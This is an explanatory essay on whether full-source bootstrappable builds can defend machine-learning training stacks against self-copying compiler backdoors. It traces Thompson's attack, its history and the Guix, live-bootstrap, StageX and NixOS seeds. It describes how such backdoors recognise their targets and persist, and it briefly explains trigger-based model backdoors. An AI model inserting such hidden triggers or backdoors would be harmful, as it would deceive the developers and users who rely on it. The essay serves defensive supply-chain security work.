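# Could bootstrappable builds protect machine-learning training stacks from compiler backdoors?

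## The tools between source code and a training run

Bootstrappable builds produce software from source code without relying on ready-made programs that nobody can inspect. They defend against compiler backdoors, which are hidden functions that a compiler adds to the programs it translates. In the best-known attack of this kind, which Ken Thompson described in 1984, a compiler inserts a backdoor into its own later versions while its source code stays clean. People who build free operating systems developed the defence. AI developers train models on many more layers of software, some of it closed, and how much of it the defence can cover depends on which tools it includes and what each was built with.

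Programmers write and read source code, but a processor executes only machine code, which consists of long sequences of numbers that encode simple instructions. A file of machine code is called a binary, and a compiler is a program that translates source code into a binary. The translation discards comments, most names and much of the structure, so people who want to know what a program does read the source and trust that the binary matches. In *Beyond Trusting Open Source Software*, the Debian developer Vagrant Cascadian (2026) shows a few lines of the Bash shell's source code, which a C programmer can follow, and then the first bytes of the compiled shell, which look like random characters.

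A compiler is a program, so an earlier compiler had to produce its binary. A compiler written in the language it compiles is self-hosting, and the previous version normally compiles each new one. Users therefore depend on an opaque binary of the old compiler to build the new one. Bootstrappable Builds, a project that works on this problem, compares it to making yoghurt, where the first step is to add yoghurt to milk. The old compiler's binary is a binary seed, meaning a binary that a build starts from but does not produce.

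### One matrix multiplication, from Python to the GPU

The training stack is all the software and firmware that runs while a model trains: the operating system, compilers, framework, libraries, drivers and GPU kernels (small programs that run on the graphics processor). One line of a training script passes through most of it. Suppose the script uses PyTorch, a widely used open-source framework, and multiplies two matrices with `C = A @ B`. Such multiplications take up most of the GPU cycles in a typical language model's forward pass, according to PyTorch's *Generating State-of-the-Art GEMMs with TorchInductor's CuteDSL backend* (a GEMM is a general matrix multiplication).

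By default, PyTorch runs the line as soon as the Python interpreter reaches it. The interpreter, itself a C program, calls PyTorch's C++ tensor library, ATen, which calls cuBLAS, NVIDIA's closed-source library of linear algebra routines. The company CloudRift traced this last step in PyTorch 2.11 on an RTX 5090 card. It found that an ordinary two-dimensional matrix multiplication goes straight into cuBLAS, and it identified the exact kernel that runs there. On this route, the user's machine usually compiles nothing and only loads the kernel, which NVIDIA compiled before shipping the library.

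NVIDIA's *Understanding PTX, the Assembly Language of CUDA GPU Computing* explains that different generations of the company's GPUs, and even different products within a generation, can have different instruction sets. Compilers therefore target PTX, a documented instruction set for a virtual processor. NVIDIA's closed-source program ptxas then translates PTX into SASS, the largely undocumented machine code of a particular GPU. NVIDIA describes ptxas as behaving more like a compiler, though people call it an assembler, which suggests line-by-line translation.

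A second route is to wrap the model in `torch.compile`. PyTorch then captures the computation and passes it to its own compiler, TorchInductor, which can generate new kernels for it. For matrix multiplication, this happens mainly in the "max-autotune" mode, which Pramodith B (2026) lists among the baselines that kernel developers most often measure against. TorchInductor checks which enabled back ends can handle the matrices' shape, layout and number format. It then generates candidate kernels from those back ends, times them on the GPU and caches the fastest.

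The candidates come from several places:

- cuBLAS again, with its precompiled kernels.
- Triton, a language and compiler that came out of OpenAI. The chain in fal's *Instruction-level control with Inline Elementwise ASM in Triton* runs from a kernel in Python syntax to Triton's own intermediate form, through several dialects of a compiler framework called MLIR, then to LLVM's intermediate language, then to PTX. NVIDIA's toolchain does the final step to machine code.
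- CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of C++ templates. Every variant needs a full run of nvcc, NVIDIA's compiler for C++ with GPU code in it.
- CuteDSL, a newer NVIDIA language with a compiler that goes from Python to MLIR. Its library can offer hundreds of configurations for one multiplication, and an NVIDIA performance model cuts them to five by default before the timing starts.

nvcc splits its input into a GPU part and a CPU part and passes the CPU part to a separate "host compiler" on the same machine, commonly GCC. TorchInductor also emits C++ when it targets the CPU, as Mochi Lab's course notes describe. An ordinary C++ compiler may therefore run during a training job, long after the framework was installed. The choice of kernel depends on measured speed, so the same script can settle on different machine code on a different GPU, and probably sometimes on the same GPU when two candidates are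 about equally fast.

An application or library may include both finished GPU binaries and PTX. If none of the binaries fits the card, the graphics driver adds one more translation by compiling the PTX when the program starts or first needs the code. NVIDIA gives the example of a program with binaries for GPU versions 7.0, 8.0 and 8.6 and PTX for 7.0. On a version 9.0 card, which came out later, only the PTX is usable, so the driver's compiler produces the machine code that runs.

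| Tool | Its part in the multiplication | Who makes it | What compiles the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python interpreter | Runs the script | Python project, open source | A C compiler, usually GCC or Clang |
| PyTorch core (ATen) | Chooses and calls a GPU routine | PyTorch project, open source | A C++ compiler, plus nvcc for its GPU code |
| TorchInductor | Generates and times candidate kernels | PyTorch project, open source | Mostly nothing: it is largely Python |
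| Triton | Turns a kernel into PTX | Begun at OpenAI, open source | A C++ compiler |
| cuBLAS | Supplies finished kernels | NVIDIA, closed | NVIDIA's internal build |
| nvcc | Turns C++ GPU code into PTX and calls a host compiler | NVIDIA | NVIDIA's internal build |
| ptxas | Turns PTX into SASS | NVIDIA, closed | NVIDIA's internal build |
| PTX compiler in the driver | Turns PTX into SASS at run time | NVIDIA, closed | NVIDIA's internal build |
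| GCC, Clang | Compile most of the open tools above | GNU and LLVM projects, open source | An earlier C++ compiler, often an older copy of the same one |

Other stacks use different tools in the middle rows. Google's XLA, which the JAX framework uses, and Apache TVM do work comparable to that of TorchInductor and Triton. All four are machine-learning compilers, which turn a model or a tensor program into code for particular hardware.

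### Which compilers have descendants

Only the last row of the table contains tools that compile their own successors. For example, a native build of GCC compiles GCC three times by default, according to GCC's *Makefile Targets*: first with the machine's existing compiler, then with the newly built GCC, and then with the second GCC. LLVM's *Advanced Build Configurations* describes the same procedure for Clang, the LLVM project's C and C++ compiler.

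The build script for Rust's compiler, rustc, downloads a recent beta release and uses it to compile the new version. It then compiles the new version again with the result, and users get the output of that second compilation. The first rustc was written in OCaml, but its developers abandoned that program long ago. An independent compiler called mrustc can build some later versions, so rustc-dev-guide's *What Bootstrapping does* slightly overstates the case when it gives a slightly older rustc as the only way to build a modern one. Cascadian traces the chain back one version at a time from 1.95 to 1.54, which mrustc can build. Because mrustc is written in C++, the chain ends outside Rust. Newer versions of mrustc can start as late as 1.90, which shortens the chain considerably.

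This ancestry hardly matters for an ordinary bug, but a backdoor that copies itself spreads through it. The blog In Pursuit of Laziness (2016) explains that if a compiler binary recognises its own source code and inserts the backdoor as it compiles, every compiler it produces also carries the backdoor, even if the source is clean.

The three-stage builds of GCC and Clang would not catch a self-copying backdoor. Both let developers compare the second and third compilers, which should be identical. This comparison detects a compiler whose output varies from run to run, or one that the original compiler translated wrongly. But a self-copying backdoor passes from the original compiler to each new compiler in turn, so the second and third still match.

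Machine-learning compilers, by contrast, do not compile their own later versions. Triton compiles GPU kernels to PTX, but its own source is C++ and Python, so no version of Triton helps compile the next. XLA and TVM compile tensor programs, but their cores are written in C++, and nobody writes a compiler as a tensor program. Although ptxas is otherwise opaque, it cannot compile itself, because it runs on the CPU and its output runs only on the GPU. A tampered copy of any of these tools could still corrupt everything it compiles, but the next release would be free of the tampering if clean compilers built it from clean source. To survive across releases without a trace in the source, a backdoor would need to be in a tool that does help compile its own later versions, which in this stack mostly means the C++ compiler.

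The word "backdoor" has a second meaning in machine learning. A model backdoor is hidden behaviour of a trained model that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model otherwise performs normally, so ordinary accuracy tests do not reveal the backdoor. The behaviour may come from the model's learned weights or from the compiled code that evaluates them. Unlike a backdoor in GCC, a model backdoor cannot by itself spread to the next version of a compiler, but a compiler can insert a model backdoor.

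### How often anyone rebuilds these tools

The people who make these tools replace their own copies often, so a bad copy would not sit undisturbed with them for years. PyTorch's developers publish nightly builds as well as numbered releases, and for version 2.14 PyTorch (2026) cut the time between freezing the code and releasing it to about three weeks (10 August to 2 September 2026). Each new version of rustc is built starting from the previous release.

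The supposition is closer to the truth for people who use the tools, because most of them never build anything. PyTorch put the 2.14 binaries on its own download site and on PyPI, the public index from which Python's installer fetches packages. These packages also come with binaries of other projects' libraries. Users can still compile PyTorch from source, and for some this is becoming the only option. PyTorch's *Notice* (2026) announced that from version 2.15 the project would stop publishing packages for CUDA 12.6, an older release of NVIDIA's GPU platform, but would keep one test build to check that the source still compiles. Users can't compile NVIDIA's closed components from source. So a small number of build machines do nearly all the rebuilding, and most users install the binaries those machines produce.

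GPU kernels are the exception, since `torch.compile` and the driver may produce them on the user's machine during the job. But the tools that produce them are themselves downloaded.

Whether frequent rebuilding helps depends on the ancestry of the compiler that does it. Rebuilding a tool like Triton replaces a tampered binary, provided that the underlying compiler is sound. But a backdoored self-hosting compiler can copy the backdoor into each new version of itself that it builds.

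### Same bits, or known origins

Two free-software movements with easily confused names deal with this gap between source and binary. Under Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate the result bit for bit. People check this by comparing cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a single bit of the file changes. Making builds reproducible takes patient work because they tend to pick up timestamps, file orderings and other incidental details of the machine. Even so, Cascadian reports that about 96% of Debian's some 37,000 source packages are reproducible, and Malka and Engelen (2026), in *Lila*, cite a rate above 90% for more than 80,000 packages in the Nix collection.

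Bootstrappability is about where the tools came from. Janneke (2023), in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*, calls software bootstrappable when it depends on no binary seed that cannot itself be built from source. Some binary has to come first, so in practice the aim is to make that seed as small as possible. In GNU Guix, a free operating system and package collection, the seed is down to a 357-byte program, small enough for a person to read in full.

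Two builders who start from the same corrupted compiler show why the first property does not give the second:

```
Builder 1: clean source + corrupted compiler = corrupted program, hash 7c1e
Builder 2: clean source + corrupted compiler = corrupted program, hash 7c1e
```

The hashes agree, so the build is reproducible, even though both programs contain the backdoor. The definition allows this because it holds the "build environment" fixed, and that includes the compiler and any flaw in it. In the 2020 talk *GNU Mes*, the developer janneke extended the yoghurt comparison, saying that if everybody follows the published recipe with the same bad starter, everybody gets the same bad yoghurt. Open Source Security's *trusting trusting trust* (2016) also warns against mistaking a reproducible build for a safe one, an error it considers common. A matching hash is good evidence that nobody altered the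 program between the build and the download, but it is not evidence about the compiler that both builders used.

A build can also be bootstrappable without being reproducible. Someone might build every tool from a readable seed and still get a binary that differs each time because of an embedded date. That person would have good reason to trust the result, but nobody else could confirm that a published binary matches it by comparing the two. The defence needs both properties, and even then it has limits. A contributor to the Reproducible Builds mailing list pointed out that bootstrapping moves the trust to the bootstrapping toolchain and does not stop every way of tampering with a build.

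A small bootstrap seed can give grounds for trusting a program only if an unbroken chain of public source code and known tools connects the two, and the program that runs is the one this chain produced. GCC might meet both conditions. They are harder to meet, for different reasons, with a PyTorch package from PyPI, a closed-source assembler, a kernel just selected by a speed test, or a trained model.

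## Thompson's compiler backdoor

The idea of a backdoor that survives recompilation came from a US Air Force review of whether Multics, a time-sharing operating system from Honeywell, was fit for secure use. *Fifty Years of Open Source Software Supply Chain Security*, by the programmer Russ Cox, dates the start of the review to March 1972. Two of the reviewers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, broke into the system in several ways and reported on it in June 1974. They called a backdoor a "trap door".

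A trap door is hardest to spot in a binary, but recompiling the altered routine removes it. Karger and Schell (2002) report in *Thirty Years Later* that the reviewers had hidden a trap door in one routine of MIT's Multics when they learned that the next version would include a recompiled copy of that routine, so they put it in a different routine.

Karger and Schell (1974), in *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, described how a trap door could survive recompilation. An attacker could change the PL/I compiler so that it added a trap door whenever it compiled part of the Multics supervisor, most of which was written in PL/I. The compiler was also written in PL/I, so it could insert the same change into the new compiler each time someone recompiled it. They estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler attacks, which came to less than $4,000. They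 thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much a nominal sum.

Paul Karger and Roger Schell only proposed the compiler trap door in their 1974 security evaluation of Multics, but they did get an ordinary trap door into the shipped product. They planted it on the MIT machine where Honeywell was developing the next version of Multics, and Honeywell delivered it to the Pentagon. It was harmless unless someone changed one instruction. Nobody found it until about a year after the report came out, when it returned an odd error during an audit at General Motors.

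### The three steps of the lecture

Ken Thompson, who created Unix with Dennis Ritchie at Bell Labs, described a working version of the compiler backdoor in his Turing Award lecture in October 1983. In the printed text, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), he credits the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document" and asks readers for the reference. Karger and Schell sent him a copy of their report.

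Thompson began with a student pastime, writing a program that prints its own source code. Such a program seems to need a copy of itself, a copy of that copy, and so on. The usual solution is to store the text once, as data, and use it twice. The same method works in English: *Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."* Anyone who follows this instruction reproduces the whole text. Thompson pointed out that such a program can also carry and reproduce any amount of extra material.

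Thompson next showed how information can exist only in a compiler's binary. C programmers write a backslash and a letter for characters they cannot type, and he supposed that he wanted to add "\v" for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The old compiler does not recognize "\v", so the new compiler's source must first give the number 11. Once he has compiled that source and installed the result, he can replace the 11 in the source with "\v", because the installed compiler recognizes it. The source no longer contains the number, but each new compiler still gets it from the binary that compiled it. Thompson called this the closest thing to a "learning" program he had seen.

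The backdoor combines the two. Thompson changed the C compiler so that when it compiled the Unix login program, it added code that accepted a password of his choosing for any user. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this change, so he added a second one. When the compiler compiled itself, the second change used the self-printing technique to put both changes into the new compiler. He compiled this source once, installed the binary and restored the clean source. The binary then reinserted both changes whenever it compiled the clean source, just as it would have passed on the number 11.

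Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects people from untrusted code. He used the C compiler as his example but said that an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode would have worked as well, and that such bugs are harder to detect at lower levels of the system.

### What happened at Bell Labs

Thompson kept the code for decades and remarked in a 2023 talk that nobody had ever asked for it. Cox then asked for it and ran it on an emulated 1975 Unix system, as he recounts in his blog post *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (research!rsc, 2023). The program has 99 lines, plus a 20-line script that prepares it. It enlarged the compiler binary by about a fifth, from 10,724 to 12,918 bytes. Cox installed the backdoored binary, rebuilt the compiler and the login program from clean source, and logged in to the most privileged account with the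 secret password. File dates show that Thompson had finished the code by June 1975, about a year after the Air Force report.

Thompson had also tried the backdoor on colleagues. Ritchie (1982), in *Joy of reproduction*, told an internet newsgroup that "we actually installed this" on another system at the Labs, where it lasted several months, and promised that no version of Unix released to others had ever contained it. Cox identifies the victims as the group behind the Programmer's Workbench (PWB), a version of Unix for software developers. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) catalogue entry *“Unix Support Group” event* names a different group and adds that a new feature, incompatible with the old compiler, lured the group in.

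*Thompson trojan put into practice* (Linderman, 2021) quotes Thompson's account, in which the PWB group recompiled the compiler twice and it grew by one byte each time. Cox reports that, because of a mistake by Thompson, the self-copying code added a spare zero byte to its stored text with every recompilation. (Unix rounded binaries up to an even length, so Cox thinks the file must have grown by two bytes at every second recompilation instead.) John Linderman recalls that a colleague then listed the names inside the binary, possibly because of the extra bytes, and found a subroutine that was not in the source.

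John Mashey, who used one of the affected machines, had mentioned the same stray name in a 1982 post, which Plotnick (1983) reprinted in *Need trojan horse info*. He thought they had found the backdoor only because Thompson had been "lazy" and written the extra code as a separate function.

The accounts differ on how it ended. Ritchie wrote that someone copied a clean binary from another system, while Thompson remembered that the group experimented until the self-copying part broke, and doubted that they ever understood what they had. Mashey's post is much earlier and comes from a user of the system, so it is better evidence than the claim, sometimes made by later writers, that nobody noticed anything. David Wheeler, whose dissertation proposes a test for compiler backdoors, writes that the attack "was never detected". Schneier on Security's *Countering “Trusting Trust”* (2006) adds that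 Thompson had also rigged the disassembler, the tool for inspecting binaries. The code that Cox ran does nothing to a disassembler, although the faulty version that PWB had, which Thompson did not keep, may have differed.

### What the attack depends on

The backdoor could survive only if its victims kept using compilers descended from Thompson's binary. According to Mashey, the C compiler was changing so quickly that an old copy could seldom compile the newest source, so his group always had to fetch the new binary too. He thought this helped the backdoor considerably. Most people who build rustc are in the same position today. Access to the source does not prevent such an attack by itself. The Pentagon's contract required Honeywell to hand over the Multics source so that the Pentagon could recompile the system, but a tampered PL/I compiler would have put the trap door back.

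Escaping the backdoor means rebuilding with a compiler from outside the family. Go allows this because anyone can start from version 1.4, which is written in C, and build each later version in turn. Few users would go to the trouble, and large programs take more work. Cox counted 714 commands in a build of Go's main tool and 3,289 in a build of kubelet, a component of the Kubernetes system for running software on many machines.

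Size and rapid change help the attacker keep victims on tampered binaries, but they also make it harder for the backdoor to find its targets. Thompson's code compared each line of source with a few exact lines from the login program and the compiler. This was enough for one version of Unix, but Cox found that it could not have worked on the previous version. In that version, the part of the compiler that held the backdoor skipped any file that did not begin with a certain character, including the compiler's own source.

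People have reproduced the attack in modern compilers, even though these are far larger. Cox wrote a version for the Go compiler that changed what a simple test program printed, and the change persisted after he rebuilt the compiler from clean source. He had expected the attack to need elaborate analysis inside the compiler, and was surprised that replacing text as the compiler reads it is enough. In Pursuit of Laziness published a version for Rust. These demonstrations show that a backdoor can recognise a large program and copy itself into it. They provide little evidence of how long it would last, since each was written for the source as it stood at the time.

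The effect of a source change on the backdoor depends on which lines change. If someone rewrites the lines that the backdoor uses to identify the login program, the next login program is clean but the compiler is still tampered with, whereas rewriting the lines that identify the compiler makes the next compiler clean, along with every compiler descended from it. If the backdoor still finds its place but the code around it has changed, the inserted text may no longer compile, and a developer will look for the reason. A backdoor that reached PyTorch through a C++ compiler could break when the source of either program changed, because it would have to recognise both, and PyTorch's developers change theirs every day.

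The attack also depends on nobody noticing it. Ritchie said that, as a precaution, the compiler left out the extra code when a user asked to see its intermediate output. But people noticed both of the backdoors planted in the 1970s through small side effects, which were an odd error in one case and a stray name and probably a few extra bytes in the other.

A large program again helps the attacker. Thompson's 2,194 extra bytes were a fifth of a small compiler but would be about 0.002% of a 100-megabyte one. Wheeler considers it impractical to compare a modern compiler's binary with its source by hand, because compilers are too big and complex and change too fast. The comparison in GCC's three-stage build would now catch Thompson's mistake, which made the backdoor grow with each generation. But it would pass the corrected version that Cox ran, which reproduced itself exactly after one round.

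### Whether such a backdoor could last

Many people who build operating systems think this kind of backdoor is too fragile to worry about. *Finding the Bottom Turtle*, an essay by a self-described purist on the subject, gives their reasoning: the backdoor has to hit one particular program several steps away, disturb no other program, and keep working as the source changes. They think this is so hard that it has probably never happened, so they start their builds from an existing system's binaries and assume those are fine.

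A commenter on the Linux news site LWN made the argument more specific. In *Bootstrappable builds*, dvdeug (2021) called it "inconceivable" that a backdoor planted in the GCC of 1995 could reach GCC 10 on AMD64, a type of processor that did not exist until 2000. The new processor is probably the weaker part of this argument. Thompson's code adds source text before the compiler translates anything, so the compiler translates the addition for whatever processor it targets. Wheeler also writes that the attack can persist when someone uses a compiler on one kind of machine to build a compiler for another. Twenty-five years of edits are a much greater obstacle, especially since GCC's developers moved from C to C++ during that time. A backdoor planted in 1995 and then left alone would almost certainly have disappeared.

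But an attacker who still has access to where a project builds or publishes its compiler can replace the backdoor whenever the source changes. Each version of the backdoor then has to survive only until the next update, perhaps a few weeks, during which most of the source stays the same. Wheeler describes how an attacker who has lost the backdoored binary could restore the backdoor by putting it into the compiler's source, waiting until the victims have compiled it, and removing the evidence in a later version.

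Attackers do maintain their backdoors. In 2024 someone hid one in xz, a widely used compression library. *Open-Source Supply Chain Security* (Cox, 2026) reports that a Linux distributor saw it cause a failure on 4 March and that the attacker released a repaired version on 9 March. The xz backdoor did not copy itself through a compiler, so it is evidence about attackers' persistence, not about Thompson's technique.

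But updating the backdoor requires lasting access, and every new binary is another chance for someone to notice a stray name or a few extra bytes. An attacker with that much access might not bother with self-copying. dvdeug argues that a subtle flaw slipped into the source, for instance through a distributor's patches, can pass for an honest mistake, while a backdoor found in a compiler binary is plainly deliberate. Cox, who takes the threat seriously, agrees that "there are far easier ways" to attack the software supply chain. Self-copying, however, lets the backdoor survive both a review of the source and a rebuild from it, which matters most against victims careful enough to do both.

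For a training stack, this makes the early ancestors of today's compilers a smaller worry than the recent ones. A forgotten backdoor from the 1990s would have had to keep working through decades of compiler changes with nobody updating it. A backdoor in the compiler binary that a PyTorch build machine installed last month would only have to work on the current source, and the attacker might still be able to repair it.

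## Building a toolchain from a few hundred bytes

A build machine can avoid inheriting a backdoored compiler by starting without a compiler binary. In a full-source bootstrap, a tiny readable program builds a slightly more capable one from source, that program builds another, and eventually one of them can compile GCC. GNU Guix switched to such a bootstrap in April 2023. According to Janneke's announcement, more than 22,000 packages were then built starting from a single 357-byte program, which the developers believed nobody had achieved since the birth of Unix.

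### Shrinking the seed from 250 MB

Until 2019 Guix started from about 250 MB of ready-made binaries, more machine code than anyone could realistically inspect. *Guix Reduces Bootstrap Seed by 50%* (2019) divides them into two roughly equal parts. One contained GCC, the GNU C library (glibc) and Binutils, which includes an assembler and a linker. The other contained a shell, the usual command-line tools and Guile, an interpreter for the programming language Scheme. Debian's equivalent was larger, at about 550 MB according to the same post.

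Guix's developers removed these binaries in three rounds. In 2019 they replaced the compiler half with about 10 MB of much simpler tools, GNU Mes and MesCC-Tools. *Guix Further Reduces Bootstrap Seed to 25%* describes the 2020 round, which replaced the shell and most of the command-line tools with Gash and Gash-Utils. These do the same jobs but are written in Scheme, and Guile runs them from source. Janneke put the seed at about 60 MiB after this round. In 2023 the developers replaced the Mes and MesCC-Tools binaries with the 357-byte program but kept Guile.

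### From hexadecimal digits to GCC

The 357-byte program, hex0, reads pairs of hexadecimal digits from a text file and writes the byte that each pair stands for, skipping spaces and comments. Given the line `58 # POP_EAX`, it writes only the byte 58, the x86 instruction for taking a value off the stack.

The source of hex0 is a file of this kind, so hex0 can build itself, just as GCC can. A backdoor can hide in that circle in GCC but not in hex0, because hex0's translation is so simple that nobody needs hex0 to do it. The Guix manual gives a short command that produces the same binary with two standard Unix tools, and a patient person could compare the digits with the bytes by eye. For these reasons, the manual counts the binary as source. The seed also has very little room for a backdoor, since Thompson's was about six times its size.

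Each program in the chain makes the next one easier to write:

| Program | Written in | What it can do that the one before could not |
|---|---|---|
| hex0 | hex0 | Turn hexadecimal digits into a binary |
| hex1 | hex0 | Work out the distance of a jump to a one-character label |
| hex2 | hex1 | Handle labels of any length and several kinds of address |
| M0 | hex2 | Let the programmer give instructions names |
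| cc_x86 | M0 | Compile a small subset of C |
| M2-Planet | That subset of C | Compile a larger subset, for several types of processor |
| GNU Mes, with its compiler MesCC | Simple C, and Scheme | Compile most of standard C, and supply a C library |
| TinyCC | C | Compile fast, and well enough to build an old GCC |
| GCC 2.95.3 | C | Compile the GNU C library |
| GCC 4.x, up to 4.9.4 | C, later C++ | Compile the C++ of newer GCC versions |

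The first few steps mostly save the programmer from counting. A jump instruction in machine code gives the distance to its destination in bytes, so anyone writing in hex0 has to count them, and count again after inserting something in between. Here is the same jump out of a loop in four notations:

```
hex0   74 14                    distance counted by hand: 20 bytes
hex1   0F84 %b                  distance to the label "b"
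hex2   74 !loop_options_done    the same, with a readable label
M0     je %loop_options_done    the name "je" stands for 0F84
```

Names and labels make it feasible to write a compiler. The compiler, cc_x86, supports only a limited form of C and is used to compile only one C program, M2-Planet. Everything before M2-Planet is specific to one type of processor, but M2-Planet can generate code for six.

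M2-Planet can compile the Scheme interpreter in GNU Mes, which is written in about 5,000 lines of deliberately simple C. The interpreter then runs MesCC, a C compiler written in Scheme. MesCC is slow because it runs in an interpreter, and it originally took five hours to compile TinyCC's 25,000 lines. Improvements cut this to about eight minutes by version 0.19 of Mes. TinyCC also had to be modified, and the first version that Guix compiles includes 31 patches.

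Getting from TinyCC to a current GCC requires building older versions first. GCC has needed a C++ compiler to build it since version 4.8, released in 2013, and TinyCC compiles only C. Guix therefore started with GCC 2.95.3 and glibc 2.2.5, both about twenty years old at the time, and worked forward to GCC 4.9.4, which it uses to build the rest of the system. The developers tried ten releases of GCC, eleven of glibc and fifteen of Binutils to find versions that worked together, and in a 2019 post they admitted to the "terrible clumsiness" of the result.

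### What Guix still took on trust

In 2023 Guix still needed a prebuilt Guile of about 25 MiB, which is about 73,000 times the size of hex0. It also needed the build machine's running Linux kernel, x86 processor and firmware. Guile does not translate the compilers' source code, but Guix uses it to start each early build, and Gash runs on it. A tampered Guile could therefore change a source file just before a compiler read it.

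The developers planned to remove Guile by making Gash run on Mes instead. Mes gained support for this in version 0.26, and *Mes 0.26 released* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2023) lists removing Guile from this part of the chain as one of the next tasks. (Janneke Nieuwenhuizen, the author of Mes, is the Janneke of the Guix announcement.) But in February 2026, a newcomer asked on Guix's IRC channel whether Guix could work without any ready-made binaries, and learned that the full chain still needed the Guile one (*IRC channel logs*, 2026).

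The seed has shrunk further, to 181 bytes on x86. Extending the chain to other processors has been slow. A grant from the Dutch foundation NLnet for ARM and RISC-V ran from April 2020 to August 2024, according to its *Full-source GNU Mes on ARM and RISC-V*. In the February 2026 logs, developers are still trying to get beyond the TinyCC stage on RISC-V. GCC 2.95.3 is older than RISC-V, and the first GCC that supports RISC-V needs a C++ compiler to build, so the developer Ekaitz Zarraga had to backport that support to GCC 4.6. ARM matters for training because some GPU servers have ARM processors.

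Nieuwenhuizen (2025) wrote in *GNU Mes' Full Source Bootstrap fixes “Trusting Trust”* that Guix could not yet "fully claim" to have fixed the problem but was close.

### Starting without an operating system

A separate project, live-bootstrap, needs neither the ready-made Guile nor a ready-made kernel. The computer starts from builder-hex0, a minimal kernel written in hex0. Its tiny first part reads the source of the second part from disk, compiles it and runs it. The second part has a simple shell, a hex0 compiler and a file system in memory, which is enough to run the build as far as TinyCC. TinyCC then compiles Fiwix, a clone of the Linux 2.0 kernel that is much simpler than Linux. The build runs on Fiwix until GCC is ready, and can then switch to a Linux kernel it has compiled itself.

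*live-bootstrap* (Štikonas, Dersey and fosslinux, 2021) also has stricter rules than Guix about what counts as source. It rejects any file that another program generated, even if the file is text. Many source releases include such files, for instance configuration scripts thousands of lines long, so that users need fewer tools. Few people read them, and the person who made the release could have altered them. In the xz attack, part of the backdoor was in a build script that appeared only in the release archives, not in the public source repository.

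This rule makes the chain much longer. Perl's source, for example, includes files that Perl itself has to generate. live-bootstrap begins with Perl 5.000, which has the fewest such files, rewrites the two remaining generator scripts in another language, and then goes through four later versions to reach 5.6.2. Bison, a parser generator, takes three rounds to build, the first with a handwritten parser. The documentation lists more than 180 steps.

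Even live-bootstrap cannot begin on an empty machine. Someone has to use another computer to download the source files and lay them out on a disk, which the project's README describes as an unsolved problem. The chain also runs only on x86, where closed firmware starts before anything on the disk.

Frans Faase, a programmer outside the project, set out to check that live-bootstrap does what its developers claim. Faase's *Verifying and documenting live-bootstrap* describes an x86 emulator that handles only the instructions the chain uses. Running the early steps in it let Faase verify the code of hex0 and look for other binaries the build might use. Faase also made a highly independent second implementation of hex0 by reproducing it with a program in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands.

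The emulator was too slow to compile GNU Mes, so for the later steps Faase ran the build on an ordinary Linux system, recorded which files and programs it opened, and turned the record into web pages that link every program to its sources. These pages cover the chain only as far as the first TinyCC. This part of the chain is the most unusual, but most of the source code comes after it. Trusting the record also requires trusting the Linux kernel, which the emulator relied on less because it checked the instructions itself.

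Faase found no hidden binary but found bugs in M2-Mesoplanet, one of the small tools around M2-Planet. Faase also thinks Mes is more complex than it needs to be to get from M2-Planet to TinyCC, and has been designing a simpler language to replace it, which would leave less to review. The part of the chain up to Mes alone runs programs more than 700 times, and Faase believes half as many runs would be enough.

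### StageX and NixOS

StageX, a Linux distribution that supplies its software as container images, uses live-bootstrap's chain to build modern compilers. StageX's *Understanding Full-Source Bootstrapping* describes a first stage that starts with the 181-byte version of hex0 and builds M2-Planet and a set of small tools, about 2 MB in all. The next stage builds a complete 32-bit system with GCC 13.1.0. Because the early chain is 32-bit, StageX then builds cross-compilers, which run on one type of processor and produce code for another, and uses them to make a native 64-bit toolchain. It uses that toolchain to build LLVM and Clang, Rust, Go and several hundred other packages.

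In July 2025 StageX developer Lance Vick reported in Guix's *IRC channel logs* (2025) that he had used 35 patches to bootstrap a complete LLVM 20 toolchain that relied on nothing from GNU. He planned to rebuild StageX with it. The toolchain's history would still include GCC, because the documented chain uses GCC to get to LLVM.

StageX also requires at least two maintainers to build each package on their own machines, with processors from different makers, and compare the results. If the hashes match, they sign the package, and StageX publishes nothing with fewer than two signatures. In their 2026 conference talk *StageX*, Grove and Vick sum up the aim as "No trust in a single human or computer". An attacker who controls one maintainer's machine could not get a tampered package published, because the other maintainer's build would differ.

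Getting the same binary from the same source on different machines does not rule out a compiler backdoor, because both maintainers could be using the same backdoored compiler. As the live-bootstrap developer fosslinux notes in LWN's *Comments on “Pulling Linux up by its bootstraps”* (2024), if builds on many machines match, then either all of them are subverted in the same way or none is. StageX's documentation is therefore wrong to say, in explaining why this works, that such a match leaves "no room for hidden compiler backdoors". It also wrongly treats a compiler that rebuilds itself identically as one that nobody has tampered with, since Thompson's corrected backdoor passes that test too.

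StageX has a good defense against a backdoor that both maintainers share, because both maintainers' compilers descend from hex0. No old compiler binary could have infected them both.

NixOS, a Linux distribution similar in design to Guix, has recently made the same change. Jansen first showed that this was possible in *A Full-Source Bootstrap for NixOS*, by joining two chains. The outer chain extends live-bootstrap to build the Nix package manager. The inner chain uses Nix to build, from another readable seed, the basic tools that NixOS had previously downloaded as binaries. The process took about 17 hours in a virtual machine and also worked on a physical computer. Jansen's system still needed a ready-made rustc binary to build the Rust compiler, which NixOS depends on, although the compiler can be bootstrapped from source.

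On 28 January 2026, the developers of Nixpkgs, the package collection behind NixOS, merged their own source bootstrap for x86 and deleted the old binary archives. In their public chat, NixOS's *Nixpkgs Stdenv* (2026), one contributor listed the non-source components the basic toolchain still needs: x86-compatible hardware and firmware, a running Linux kernel, a program that can run Nix builds, and the seed. The contributor added that live-bootstrap could supply the kernel and the Nix program, as in Jansen's work. According to NixOS, the chain had reached GCC 15 by May, which is recent enough to compile most of the open-source software that a training run depends on.

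### What the seed guarantees

If the hardware and the source code contain no backdoors, a complete chain guarantees that no compiler in it descends from a hidden binary. Each compiler is built from public source by an earlier program that was also built from public source, back to a file that people can read. Even if someone backdoored a GCC binary in 1995, or last month, the chain doesn't use that binary, so Thompson's backdoor can't spread through it to the new compilers.

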